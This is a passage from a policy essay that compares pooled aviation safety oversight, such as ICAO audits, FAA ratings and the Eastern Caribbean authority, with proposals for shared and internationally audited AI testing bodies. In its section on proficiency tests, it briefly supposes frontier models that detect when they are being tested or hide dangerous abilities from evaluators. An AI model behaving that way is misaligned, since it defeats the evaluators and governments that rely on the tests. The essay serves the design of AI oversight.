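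The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which replaced the Joint Aviation Authorities, can issue an airline's certificate itself. It did so four times between December 2021 and May 2024, for Hungary, Portugal, Malta and Germany. The United States accepted only certificates issued by the airline's own state, so an airline with a certificate from EASA could not get permission to fly its own aircraft there.

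The FAA's *Foreign Air Operator Certificates Issued by a Regional Safety Oversight Organization* (2024) has allowed the agency since January 2025 to accept a regional body's certificate if the airline's home state is a member. When it proposed the rule, the FAA said it would first review in detail how the state and the regional body had divided the work. The rule departs from an ICAO standard that still requires the airline's own state to issue the certificate, so the FAA planned to notify ICAO of a difference. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces US regulations.

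Setting up a regional body can be slow. In 1998, Pacific ministers decided to create theirs, but the treaty came into force only in 2005, after five of the ten states had ratified it. The East African agency began work within two months after its founding protocol was signed in 2007, because it could be attached to an existing community of states.

### Delegating the work but not the responsibility

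Under the Chicago Convention, a state can ask a regional body to inspect an airline but remains responsible for the airline's oversight. ICAO therefore expects each state to keep enough capability to monitor the work it delegates. The national authority also remains in charge of day-to-day surveillance of airlines and other aviation companies.

If a regional inspector recommends that a government suspend its only airline, someone in that government has to understand the evidence, sign the order and defend it when the airline objects. This is easier than employing an expert in every specialty, but it still takes at least one or two people who know aviation well. A state that can't afford them isn't really delegating, because it can't tell whether the regional body is doing a good job.

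ICAO could help by assessing regional organisations on their members' behalf, and it has a programme for this. A regional organisation applies voluntarily and assesses itself against standard questions. An ICAO team then visits, collects evidence and identifies problems. If the organisation corrects them, ICAO scores its ability to carry out particular tasks.

The original plan for the Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS), set out in ICAO's *GASOS Concept of Operations*, would also have let national regulators apply for recognition, so that a small state could have delegated work to a strong foreign regulator. One regional organisation took part in a pilot assessment in 2018. In 2019 ICAO's Council approved the scheme in phases for advisory work and assistance, but not for issuing certificates, according to ICAO's *Implementation Support*.

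ICAO has since renamed the scheme the RSOO/RAIO Assessment Programme, after the regional bodies that oversee safety (RSOOs) or investigate accidents (RAIOs). It is open for applications, but no organisation's score seems to be public, so a state that wants to know how well its regional body performs still has to find out for itself.

### Six parliaments and one rating

Pooling can go wrong even when states share a regulator with its own staff. Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines all rely on the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA). The FAA (2020) gave them a joint Category 2 rating on 8 May 2020.

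The FAA had reviewed the authority in 2019 and made 14 recommendations, according to the *Communiqué* (2020) of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), to which all six belong. Caribbean News Global's *OECS engages FAA to restore Category 1 aviation system rating* reports that the authority had met 11 of them. The other three required changes in the law, which its inspectors had no power to make.

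The governments were slow to make these changes. Two years after the downgrade, they signed a declaration of intent to harmonise their aviation laws and give the authority more power, as Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022) reports. In 2024 the authority still needed more autonomy from direct political influence, according to Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024). A year later, Antigua.news' *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* (2025) reported that the upgrade depended on legislation across the member territories.

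Passing harmonised laws in every state was already one of the main challenges when the islands first worked towards Category 1, according to Searchlight (2006). Pooling inspectors makes each specialist easier to afford, but each extra member adds another parliament that can delay a reform. If each of six parliaments independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing a law within two years, the chance that all six do so is 53 per cent.

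The six were still in Category 2 on the FAA's list of April 2025, nearly five years after the downgrade. Costa Rica took 21 months to regain Category 1 and Mexico 28, though each had only one government to organise. According to Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*, the authority's director-general later said that the regulatory reforms were complete but that the FAA's preliminary visit and assessment were still to come. The FAA does not appear to have upgraded the islands since.

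Category 2 does not stop American airlines from bringing tourists, and LIAT, the regional airline, could keep its existing American routes. The rating also does not apply to airports, as St Vincent's prime minister said at the time in Searchlight's *East Caribbean aviation system downgraded due to multiple deficiencies* (2020). Local reports sometimes exaggerate the consequences. Village Voice News (2025), for example, calls the rating an economic stranglehold on islands where tourism provides more than 60 per cent of GDP.

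The islands' own airlines are affected most. They can't use their own aircraft to open routes to US territory, even nearby Puerto Rico, or add code-shares with US airlines. Those code-shares matter to an island that relies on connections from a neighbour's larger airport.

WiredJA's *V. C. Bird International Airport in Antigua aiming to regain Category 1Status* complains that Antigua could pass every law and hire every expert and still remain in Category 2 because of Dominica or Grenada. The complaint is reasonable, because if the missing power exists in five states but not the sixth, only the sixth state's airlines are beyond the authority's reach. A joint rating gives the other states a reason to press the one that lags behind, but five years in Category 2 suggest this pressure was not very effective.

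Montserrat also belongs to the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, but it kept the United Kingdom's Category 1 rating because, as a British territory, it comes under British oversight, ch-aviation reports. An independent state can hire a strong foreign regulator to do the work, but it is still responsible for the result.

### Does pooling raise scores?

There is little evidence on whether pooling inspectors works. ICAO recommends pooling because its audits kept finding states without enough money or qualified staff. Those findings are good evidence of a need, but they don't show that regional bodies meet it. On the website for its assessment programme, ICAO acknowledges that many states still fall short of its standards despite these bodies and other help.

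Simply comparing members with non-members would mislead, because weak regulators have the most reason to join. BAGASOO, the West African regional body, supported Nigeria before the country's audit score rose, but Nigeria made many other changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much BAGASOO contributed. In the Eastern Caribbean, ICAO had not audited Dominica by the end of 2024, so one of the six had no audit score to compare.

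A better study would measure how states' scores for qualified staff changed after they joined a regional body, and compare that with the change in similar states that stayed out. Pooling is supposed to solve the staffing problem, so a regional body that leaves this score unchanged is probably not worth its cost.

Radu's presentation calls for regional bodies to have more secure finances and for their members to delegate to them more effectively. The two are related, because a government that keeps most decisions for itself has little reason to pay a regional body for advice. ICAO suggests that members could add a safety charge to passengers' fares, which would make a regional body less dependent on donors and on annual votes in several parliaments. But where few people fly, the charge would have to be high to raise much.

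A regional body may also lose staff to airlines that pay more, just as national regulators do. If it raises pay to keep them, it may attract the last good inspectors from its member states, leaving those states with nobody able to check its work.

Pooling can make inspectors more independent. An inspector from another island is less likely to owe his job to a minister who wants to protect the local airline. ICAO advises that staff of a regional body should not take instructions from anyone outside it. But the heads of the national aviation authorities normally govern the regional body, with one vote each, so governments can still put pressure on its director through the budget.

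### Why AI tests are easier to share

Sharing inspectors brings limited savings in aviation because the inspectors still have to examine every airline. If a pool grows from six states to twelve and the new members have similar airlines, the work doubles. By contrast, a test of an AI model costs about the same whether one government uses the result or fifty do, provided they all have the same version of the model.

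In the earlier staffing example, a body that tested 12 models a year in six risk areas needed about 39 evaluators. If twenty governments each tested the same 12 models separately, they would need about 780 evaluators in total, but a shared body could do the work with about 39. If they split equally an annual budget of £66 million, roughly that of the British institute, each would pay £3.3 million a year.

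Some costs do grow with membership. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in Kiswahili, and AI graders are less reliable in some languages. Each member could therefore lend reviewers who speak its languages, as small aviation authorities lend inspectors. Members might also want tests of local risks, such as fraud that imitates a mobile payment service common in their region.

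A shared body would help a country such as Kenya, whose institute wrote test tasks for the network but relied on Singapore to run them. If Kenya and its neighbours owned a testing platform together, they could repeat those tests on each new model without asking Singapore. The East African aviation agency got started quickly because the East African Community already existed, and an AI testing body could also build on an existing regional organisation. The Pacific treaty took seven years, which would be far too long for AI.

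The main obstacle is access to models. A developer might prefer to deal with one secure laboratory rather than twenty governments, but it may also fear that all twenty could obtain whatever the laboratory learns. In September 2026 even Britain's institute temporarily lost access to some new American models, and a new body with many owners would probably find it harder to get access. The new body might have to start with models already on the market, which are still worth testing because most of its members' citizens would use those versions.

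Funding an AI testing body would also be awkward, because governments that don't pay could still read the published results for free. In aviation, by contrast, an authority that doesn't pay its regional body gets no inspections. The members of an AI testing body could publish the main findings and share the detailed records only with those who contribute. That would give governments a reason to pay without hiding a serious danger from everyone else.

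### The EU AI Office as a shared authority

The EU already has something like pooled AI testing. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office, so Malta and Latvia don't each need a laboratory to test frontier models. National authorities still supervise many of the products that companies build with those models.

This goes further than delegation in aviation. A Pacific state remains responsible for the tasks it hands to its regional office, whereas EU members have given the Commission the power itself. The AI Act also applies directly in every member state, so the EU doesn't have to wait for each parliament to pass a matching law, as the Eastern Caribbean does. If the AI Office finds a dangerous model, the Commission can act for the whole EU market.

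Other regions can't easily copy this, because few have a common legislature or a court that can enforce its laws. Even in Europe, the Joint Aviation Authorities worked without legal powers for 12 years before the EU adopted the law that created EASA. The international network of AI testing institutes is closer to that early stage, since it can compare methods but can't give its members orders. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would give a network of institutes authority, but governments would first have to agree to it.

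The AI Office also shows that a shared body does not have to replace national ones. France, for example, has its own institute. Having both costs more, but it leaves at least one member with people who can judge the shared body's work.

### What each state would still need

In aviation, a state must be able to monitor the work it delegates, and the same rule would suit AI testing. The table illustrates how a group of states outside the EU might divide the work, but it is not an existing proposal.

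| Task | What the shared body does | What each state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Designs and runs the tests and contains the model | Reviewers for its languages and a way to request tests of local risks |
| Reading results | Supplies the full report, the records and the limits of the test | Staff who can question them |
| Acting on results | Says how serious the danger is and which versions it affects | A law and a named official who can restrict the model |
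| Incident reports | Looks for patterns across members and retests the model | An office that hospitals, banks and the public can contact |

Interpreting a test result takes more skill than it may seem. If a report states that a model failed to break into a simulated network, an official should ask how many attempts the testers made, how many tokens they allowed and whether the model got stuck on something irrelevant. A team of three or four could interpret these results for a small state, especially if one of them had spent a year working at the shared body.

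The power to act is harder to arrange. If a small country orders a developer to restrict a model, the developer may stop serving that country, which protects people there but denies them a useful tool. An order from twenty countries at once would be harder to ignore. The members could agree beforehand that a certain finding triggers the same restriction in every member country, but each would need the law in place before an emergency. The shared body's experts should publish their finding without waiting for a vote, because otherwise a government that wants to attract the developer could try to block it.

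Each member state needs a national office to take incident reports, because the shared body won't hear about most problems directly. A hospital in Grenada is unlikely to write to a testing laboratory abroad when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The national office can take the hospital's report, find out which version of the model was involved and pass the report to the shared body. If three members report the same fault in a month, the shared body has good reason to test for it.

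An audit of such a group should rate the shared laboratory once and each member's laws and enforcement separately. A member with no power to restrict a model would then fail on that point without lowering the other members' ratings, as one member's failure does in the Eastern Caribbean. Outsiders could also see that the members' test results are reliable even where one government can't act on them.

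### When the shared body is wrong

Even a good shared testing body may miss a dangerous capability, and then all its members miss it. If they had tested separately, one of them might have caught it and warned the rest.

But small states working alone would probably be worse testers. If three weak bodies each miss the capability 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it 21.6 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than one good shared body. They would also raise more false alarms between them. Their errors would probably be correlated, because small bodies with little money would tend to use the same free software and public tests.

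A second good body would be much more valuable. If it also misses the capability 20 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the first body's, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But the two bodies have to use different methods. If half of each body's misses come from a flaw in a shared method, both miss the capability about 11 per cent of the time.

Two regional bodies could therefore each rerun a sample of the other's most important tests, using methods they choose themselves. They would need to exchange detailed records when their results differ, as the network's members did in their first joint exercise. For tests on biological weapons, they might have to limit this exchange to a few staff with security clearance.

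Members also need a quick way to learn that an earlier result was wrong. The shared body could keep a list of the model versions and tests behind each finding and send every national office a correction when it discovers an error. Each state would need someone who reads the correction and can reopen the decision to allow the model.

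## Who could run the audits, and what a failing rating would cost

In aviation, ICAO audits nearly every state. The FAA does its own assessments, and airlines from states that fail them lose business. For AI, Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a new organisation carry out the audits and that all its member states impose the penalties.

### An organisation that certifies states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify states that had adopted and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. The proposal takes this division of work from ICAO, along with the idea that the auditor should help states that fall short. It also borrows from the International Maritime Organization, whose audits can lead ports to detain a country's ships or turn them away.

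The sample standards use three kinds of licence. A company would need a licence for each model it trained with more than a set amount of computation, and would have to tell its regulator beforehand about the data, the training method and the hardware. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

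In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations for a model, but only as an example that regulators would have to adjust. If a better algorithm cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take 10^23 and fall below the threshold. Growing budgets, meanwhile, push unremarkable models above it. The World Internet Conference avoids both problems by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for computation. But a regulator can't measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule that applies before training probably has to use computation.

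The sample limits also leave a gap. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A company could therefore train a model of that size in a data centre just too small to need a licence, and the regulator would have to rely on the company to report the training.

Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips, and perhaps models, to those states. Governments already coordinate similar controls under agreements on missile technology and chemical weapons. Those agreements have a "no undercut" policy, so a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another.

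To get its certificate, a government would first have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this plan, sanctions would apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them.

The arrangement depends on big markets staying in it. Suppose an uncertified state's AI companies make $500 million a year in profit from customers in certified states, and meeting the standards would cost the state and its companies $300 million a year. The state gains by joining. But if a market with half of those customers leaves the scheme, staying out would put only $250 million a year at risk, which is less than the cost of joining. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's departure could set off a cascade of departures.

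The IAIO would monitor companies as a service for countries too small to build a regulator. Its inspectors would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any penalty. This resembles the regional pooling of aviation inspectors, except that the IAIO would also certify the states that used its service, so it would partly be assessing its own work. The plan includes separate branches for monitoring and certification, which would help, but both would still answer to the same governing board.

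The evidence that such a system would work is thin. Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously, but ICAO had no mandatory audits for the first 55 years of that period. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations on money laundering in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. Their best evidence is a study that found treaties linked to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. However, governments may attach trade penalties mainly to the treaties they already take seriously.

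### What later proposals would change

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, thinks the ICAO model is too weak. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), he argues that expert bodies of this type can only make recommendations, and that AI needs a treaty organisation with binding standards. He would begin with a general treaty and add protocols as governments agreed on more, including one for a shared facility to evaluate frontier models.

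Huang is right about ICAO's own powers but leaves out the FAA and the European Commission, which can penalize a state for poor oversight without any new treaty. A binding treaty could give the standards more legitimacy, since every state would have a say in them, but it would not by itself make a government shut out a non-compliant neighbour.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to the World Internet Conference. Huang uses the same name for his design, but he describes what such an organisation should become.

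Other proposals start with a smaller group of states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for a coalition of democracies that would let AI services into their markets only if the services met verifiable safety standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition with an executive council and a technical body. The agreement would restrict AI research and the use of chips, which goes far beyond rating regulators, but its draft articles settle practical matters such as who pays.

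A less political option would be to extend the networks that already help countries trust one another's laboratories and certifiers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) names two, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, and notes that they would have to expand into AI. They could check whether a testing body keeps good records and gets correct results, but would be less suited to judging whether a minister would dare to stop a release.

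### Three possible auditors

The table applies the aviation experience to AI as an illustration.

| | Universal body, like ICAO | One large market, like the FAA | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | All members, slowly | The government that runs the audits | The founders, then later members too |
| Who pays? | All members, through dues and borrowed experts | That government | Members, perhaps according to income |
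| Who can refuse? | Any state, at some cost to its reputation | Any state willing to lose the market | Non-members, and members willing to leave |
| Who audits the auditor? | Its own internal auditors, unless members appoint others | Its legislature and courts | An outside panel, if members agree to one |

A universal body would have the most legitimacy but would be the slowest to start, because nearly 200 governments would first have to agree on standards for AI testing. Trager and colleagues also observe that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have similar interests in aviation and nuclear power, but not in AI. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats would make it easier for the United States and China to join, but other states would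 find it harder to believe that either country would ever get a bad rating.

A government with a large market could start audits much sooner. The European Union, for example, could announce that it will rely on foreign test results only from testing bodies its officials have assessed. But when the FAA is accused of commercial bias, it can point to standards the other government had already accepted. An American or European auditor of AI testing would lack this defense because it would have to write its own standards.

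A coalition seems the best place to start. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, likewise suggests starting with a few major players. Two existing groups each have part of what a coalition would need. The international network of testing bodies has run joint tests but can't impose penalties. Pax Silica, a technology partnership led by the United States, brings together governments that care about chips and secure supply chains. Ten of them signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies on 15 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States belong to both groups.

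Those six could audit one another first and then open the scheme to applicants. The order matters because outsiders will reasonably conclude that the audit is a trade barrier if the founders exempt themselves. But the founders would be tempted to go easy on each other, since British auditors inspecting Australia would know that Australian auditors were coming to Britain the next year. The coalition could forbid any two members from auditing each other and let a panel from outside the group recheck a few audits each year.

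The largest members can also use money to influence results. Under the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, executive council members pay for the regular budget and decide how to divide it. A country that pays half the budget can threaten to leave just before its own audit. The coalition could limit any one member's share and collect the money several years ahead. The sums need not be large. Thirty staff at £150,000 each would cost £4.5 million a year, about 7 per cent of the reported budget of Britain's institute, although proficiency tests on specially trained models would add to the cost.

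### A model does not have to land

The FAA can enforce its rating because the United States controls which foreign airlines land at its airports. A rating of a state's AI testing would be harder to enforce, because someone in Toronto can query a model running on another continent without passing a border check.

Governments could still order app stores, cloud providers and payment firms to stop dealing with a developer from a failing state, and fine a bank that used its model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes similar border measures against uncertified AI agents, supported by programmable payment systems and cryptographic records of origin. These measures would work well against hospitals and large companies, which have lawyers and fear fines. They would do little to stop a fraudster with a foreign account, who is one of the people governments most want to keep away from a dangerous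 model.

Downloadable models are even harder to handle. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone in a certified country can copy the model, adapt it and sell it under a new name. That country's government could then regulate only the local company offering the service, so it would have to make that company get the model tested. This requirement is sensible, but by then the rating of the developer's home state has lost most of its effect.

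An aircraft also has a nationality, which identifies the regulator responsible for it, but a model has no equivalent. A French company might train a model in the United Arab Emirates and serve it from Ireland. Trager and colleagues would assign responsibility based on where the company trained the model, which at least gives a definite answer. But French officials may know far more about the company than Emirati officials do.

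The proposed import ban covers not only models but also goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI. For physical goods, this looks unworkable. Suppose a car has 40 suppliers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having used an uncertified model somewhere in its design work. The chance that at least one did is 55 per cent, and nobody could find out by examining the car. A narrower rule covering only products and services that run an uncertified model would catch less but would be enforceable.

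### What a second-category rating could restrict

If a coalition adopted two ratings like the FAA's and put a state in Category 2, the mildest consequence would be that other governments stopped relying on its test results. They would have to repeat the tests before accepting a model that the state's testing body had cleared.

In the earlier staffing example, a full test took 144 person-weeks. If ten governments each repeated it, they would spend 1,440 person-weeks, or about 33 years of one evaluator's work, on a single model. They would do better to let one of them repeat it for all ten and charge the developer. Even then, the developer would lose about six weeks, a significant delay when the best models improve so quickly. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to complain to its own government about the state of the national testing body.

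This penalty works only on governments that already have recognition to lose, and few do. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed have relatively stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. A coalition would therefore first have to offer recognition to the states that pass. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues similarly that certificates for AI products matter only when markets and policies give people a reason to care about them.

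Governments could also refuse to buy models from Category 2 states. This is easy to enforce because governments control their contracts. It would hurt developers that sell to health services and tax offices but do little to those whose customers are mostly private.

Restricting market entry would be much more severe. The FAA freezes an airline's flights at their current level, but a freeze would work badly for software. A developer that could keep selling its existing model but not release a new version couldn't fix a security flaw. The coalition would have to allow repairs and decide, several times a month, whether an update was a repair or a new product.

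The restriction would be fairer with an exception borrowed from aviation. An airline from a Category 2 country can hire a properly supervised aircraft and crew, and a developer from a Category 2 state could similarly submit its model to a testing body in a Category 1 state. This would protect a careful company from its government's failings, but it would also relieve the government of some pressure to improve, as happened when Europe exempted Indonesia's national airline from its ban. That still seems better than keeping out a safe model.

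A ban on chip exports is the least targeted of these tools. It would affect universities, hospitals and small companies that have never trained a frontier model, and it would not remove the chips a country already has. Buyers can also rent computing power abroad. Partly for this reason, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China on 16 November 2026 to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that such controls only delay dangerous models, because more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computation these models need.

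A chip ban would also be unfair to countries with no frontier AI to test. Kenya has no frontier developer, so a weak regulator there poses little danger, and a low score would mainly reflect the country's poverty. ICAO marks some audit questions "not applicable", and a coalition could do the same for states that host neither large developers nor large data centres.

The leverage also differs from aviation in a way that favours the strongest states. The United States has leverage in aviation because foreign airlines want to fly there, but in AI most of the world wants access to American models. If a coalition without the United States put it in Category 2 and barred its new models, the coalition's own companies would lose some of the best software available. American developers would lose revenue too, so the threat would put some pressure on the United States, but few governments would want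 to carry it out.

### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on certification would probably be lawful. The main World Trade Organization agreements let governments restrict trade in goods and services to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. The agreements also contain exceptions for essential security interests. This assumes that existing trade law covers AI, which Trager and colleagues say is debatable.

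A government relying on the health exception might have to show that its restriction was necessary. A WTO panel would consider how important the aim was, how much the restriction contributed to that aim, how much trade the restriction blocked, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

Preventing mass deaths is obviously important, but it is less clear that a ban contributes to that goal if people can download the banned model anyway. Rating whole countries looks even harder to justify, because the importing government could test each model instead of banning all of a country's models. Testing each model is more realistic than inspecting every foreign airline, since evaluators can query a foreign model without leaving their own country.

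The exception for models tested in a Category 1 state would therefore also help legally, because a coalition could argue that it bars only models that no competent body has examined. Its case would be stronger if the standards were international, since the WTO's agreement on technical trade barriers relies heavily on such standards to prevent favouritism. Rules that ten allied governments wrote in private may not qualify as international standards. This gives a universal body an advantage, and gives a coalition a reason to let any state apply.

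### What the auditors would have to see

Developers and their governments would worry that foreign auditors might take the developers' secrets. The usual reply is that the auditors would examine the regulator and have no access to the model. Trager and colleagues describe national agencies as a "firewall" between companies and the international organisation.

The reply holds well for laws, budgets and staff qualifications, but it is weaker for records. By a rough count, seven of the 18 sample questions in the illustrative audit require test reports, access logs or similar records about a company's model. A report on an unreleased model could show a competitor what the model can do and how the developer achieved it.

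Auditors could read such papers in a locked room and take no copies. They could also choose tests from a year ago, because most of the secrets in them would be out of date. But they would then be judging how the testing body worked a year ago, and this field changes quickly.

The IAEA's experience suggests that some governments will share secrets with an international body if it handles them carefully. After inspectors learned of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider intelligence from member states. It limited access to this intelligence to a few people, had staff sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. States could also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues expect that these measures would help but that states would still withhold some of what they know about frontier AI.

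Proposing a change to the standards can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, and its regulator asks the IAIO to lower the licensing threshold accordingly. Explaining why would reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could sometimes consider a standard without hearing the reasons for it. China and the United States would presumably find it hard to accept an unexplained standard from each other.

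If auditors see only the regulator's procedures, they also can't tell whether its tests give correct answers. They would need a proficiency test to find that out.

An organiser can run an audit without any company secrets by training variants of an open model to have hidden abilities, which the testing body must then find. But the strongest models may behave differently, so a testing body could find every hidden ability in a fairly simple open model and still miss one in a frontier model that detects the test or shows the ability only after weeks of skilled prompting.

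To use a frontier model, the organiser would need its weights, which no developer is likely to hand over. The developer could train the variants with hidden abilities itself and let testing bodies query them remotely. But it would then be designing the test for the bodies that examine its products, and it might want them to pass easily or fail badly. An independent evaluator could work inside the company to choose the hidden abilities and keep the answers, though the company would still have to trust that one outsider.

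Auditors don't need access to the model to audit procedures. The same is partly true of proficiency tests, but not for the models that worry governments most. A rating should state which kinds of model a testing body has shown it can test, so that nobody mistakes success with open models for proof that it can test every kind.

### Where the auditors would come from

Few people can evaluate frontier models, but auditing governments would not require many of them. There are about a dozen testing bodies, including those of India and China. Auditing each one every two years would mean six audits a year. If each audit took three evaluators six weeks, the work would take 108 person-weeks a year, or two to three full-time employees.

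Lawyers and ordinary auditors could do much of the rest after some training, since most of the sample questions don't require them to judge a test.

Independence is the bigger problem, because most qualified evaluators work for a developer or for one of the testing bodies under audit. ICAO also borrows most of its auditors from governments, but it has more than a hundred auditors and 193 states to choose from. If Britain's institute supplied half of the AI evaluators, the scheme would have few people who could audit Britain and had never worked with its staff.

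The auditing body could recruit from universities and, for a year or two, bar former employees of developers from audits that concern their old company. A stricter ban would exclude many of the best candidates, since the companies have trained many of the people who understand these models. The auditing body could also employ a small permanent team and pay it well. Borrowed evaluators cost less, but a testing body that lends three evaluators for six weeks may have to postpone a test, and it will be most reluctant to lend them when a powerful new model is about to arrive.

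### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an audit that neither country accepted would leave out the governments that matter most. Neither country objects in principle to international audits in aviation. Both admitted ICAO's auditors in 2024, and Chinese law recognises foreign aviation certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

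At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump's position seems to rule out a universal auditor, but not necessarily an American programme that rates other countries, as the FAA does in aviation.

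The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures at home. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump and six American technology companies had signed a White House accord under which the companies would police themselves with internal controls and an outside auditor. Those auditors would examine the companies, so a foreign government could not learn from the accord whether CAISI, the American testing body, does good work. If the companies follow through, they will need experienced evaluators and may well hire the people an international audit team would want.

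China has been much more welcoming to international organisations. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But China could support an organisation that shares technology without letting its inspectors read test reports on Chinese models.

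These positions would probably lead to two rival schemes, one that the United States runs with its allies and another under the organisation that China proposed. A country that buys models from both sides might then need two certificates based on different standards. Developers would tend to choose the scheme that was easier to satisfy.

The threat of losing access to chips after a failing rating would also put little pressure on China, because Washington already restricts them. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been few orders even for that. The United States could offer better chips in return for a successful audit, but it withholds them both for safety and to preserve its lead, and an audit would not remove the second reason.

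In September 2026, however, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the exchanges, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he instead stressed an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

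An exchange of testing practices is far short of an audit, but it could include a useful experiment in which a third country gives American and Chinese testers the same proficiency test, using variants of an open model. Each side would do the test in its own country and return its answers by an agreed date, without admitting foreign inspectors or revealing company secrets. Each government would learn how far it could trust the other's results on models of that kind. Singapore has the skills to organise the test, but because it signed the Pax Silica declaration, Beijing might ask to choose a co-organiser.
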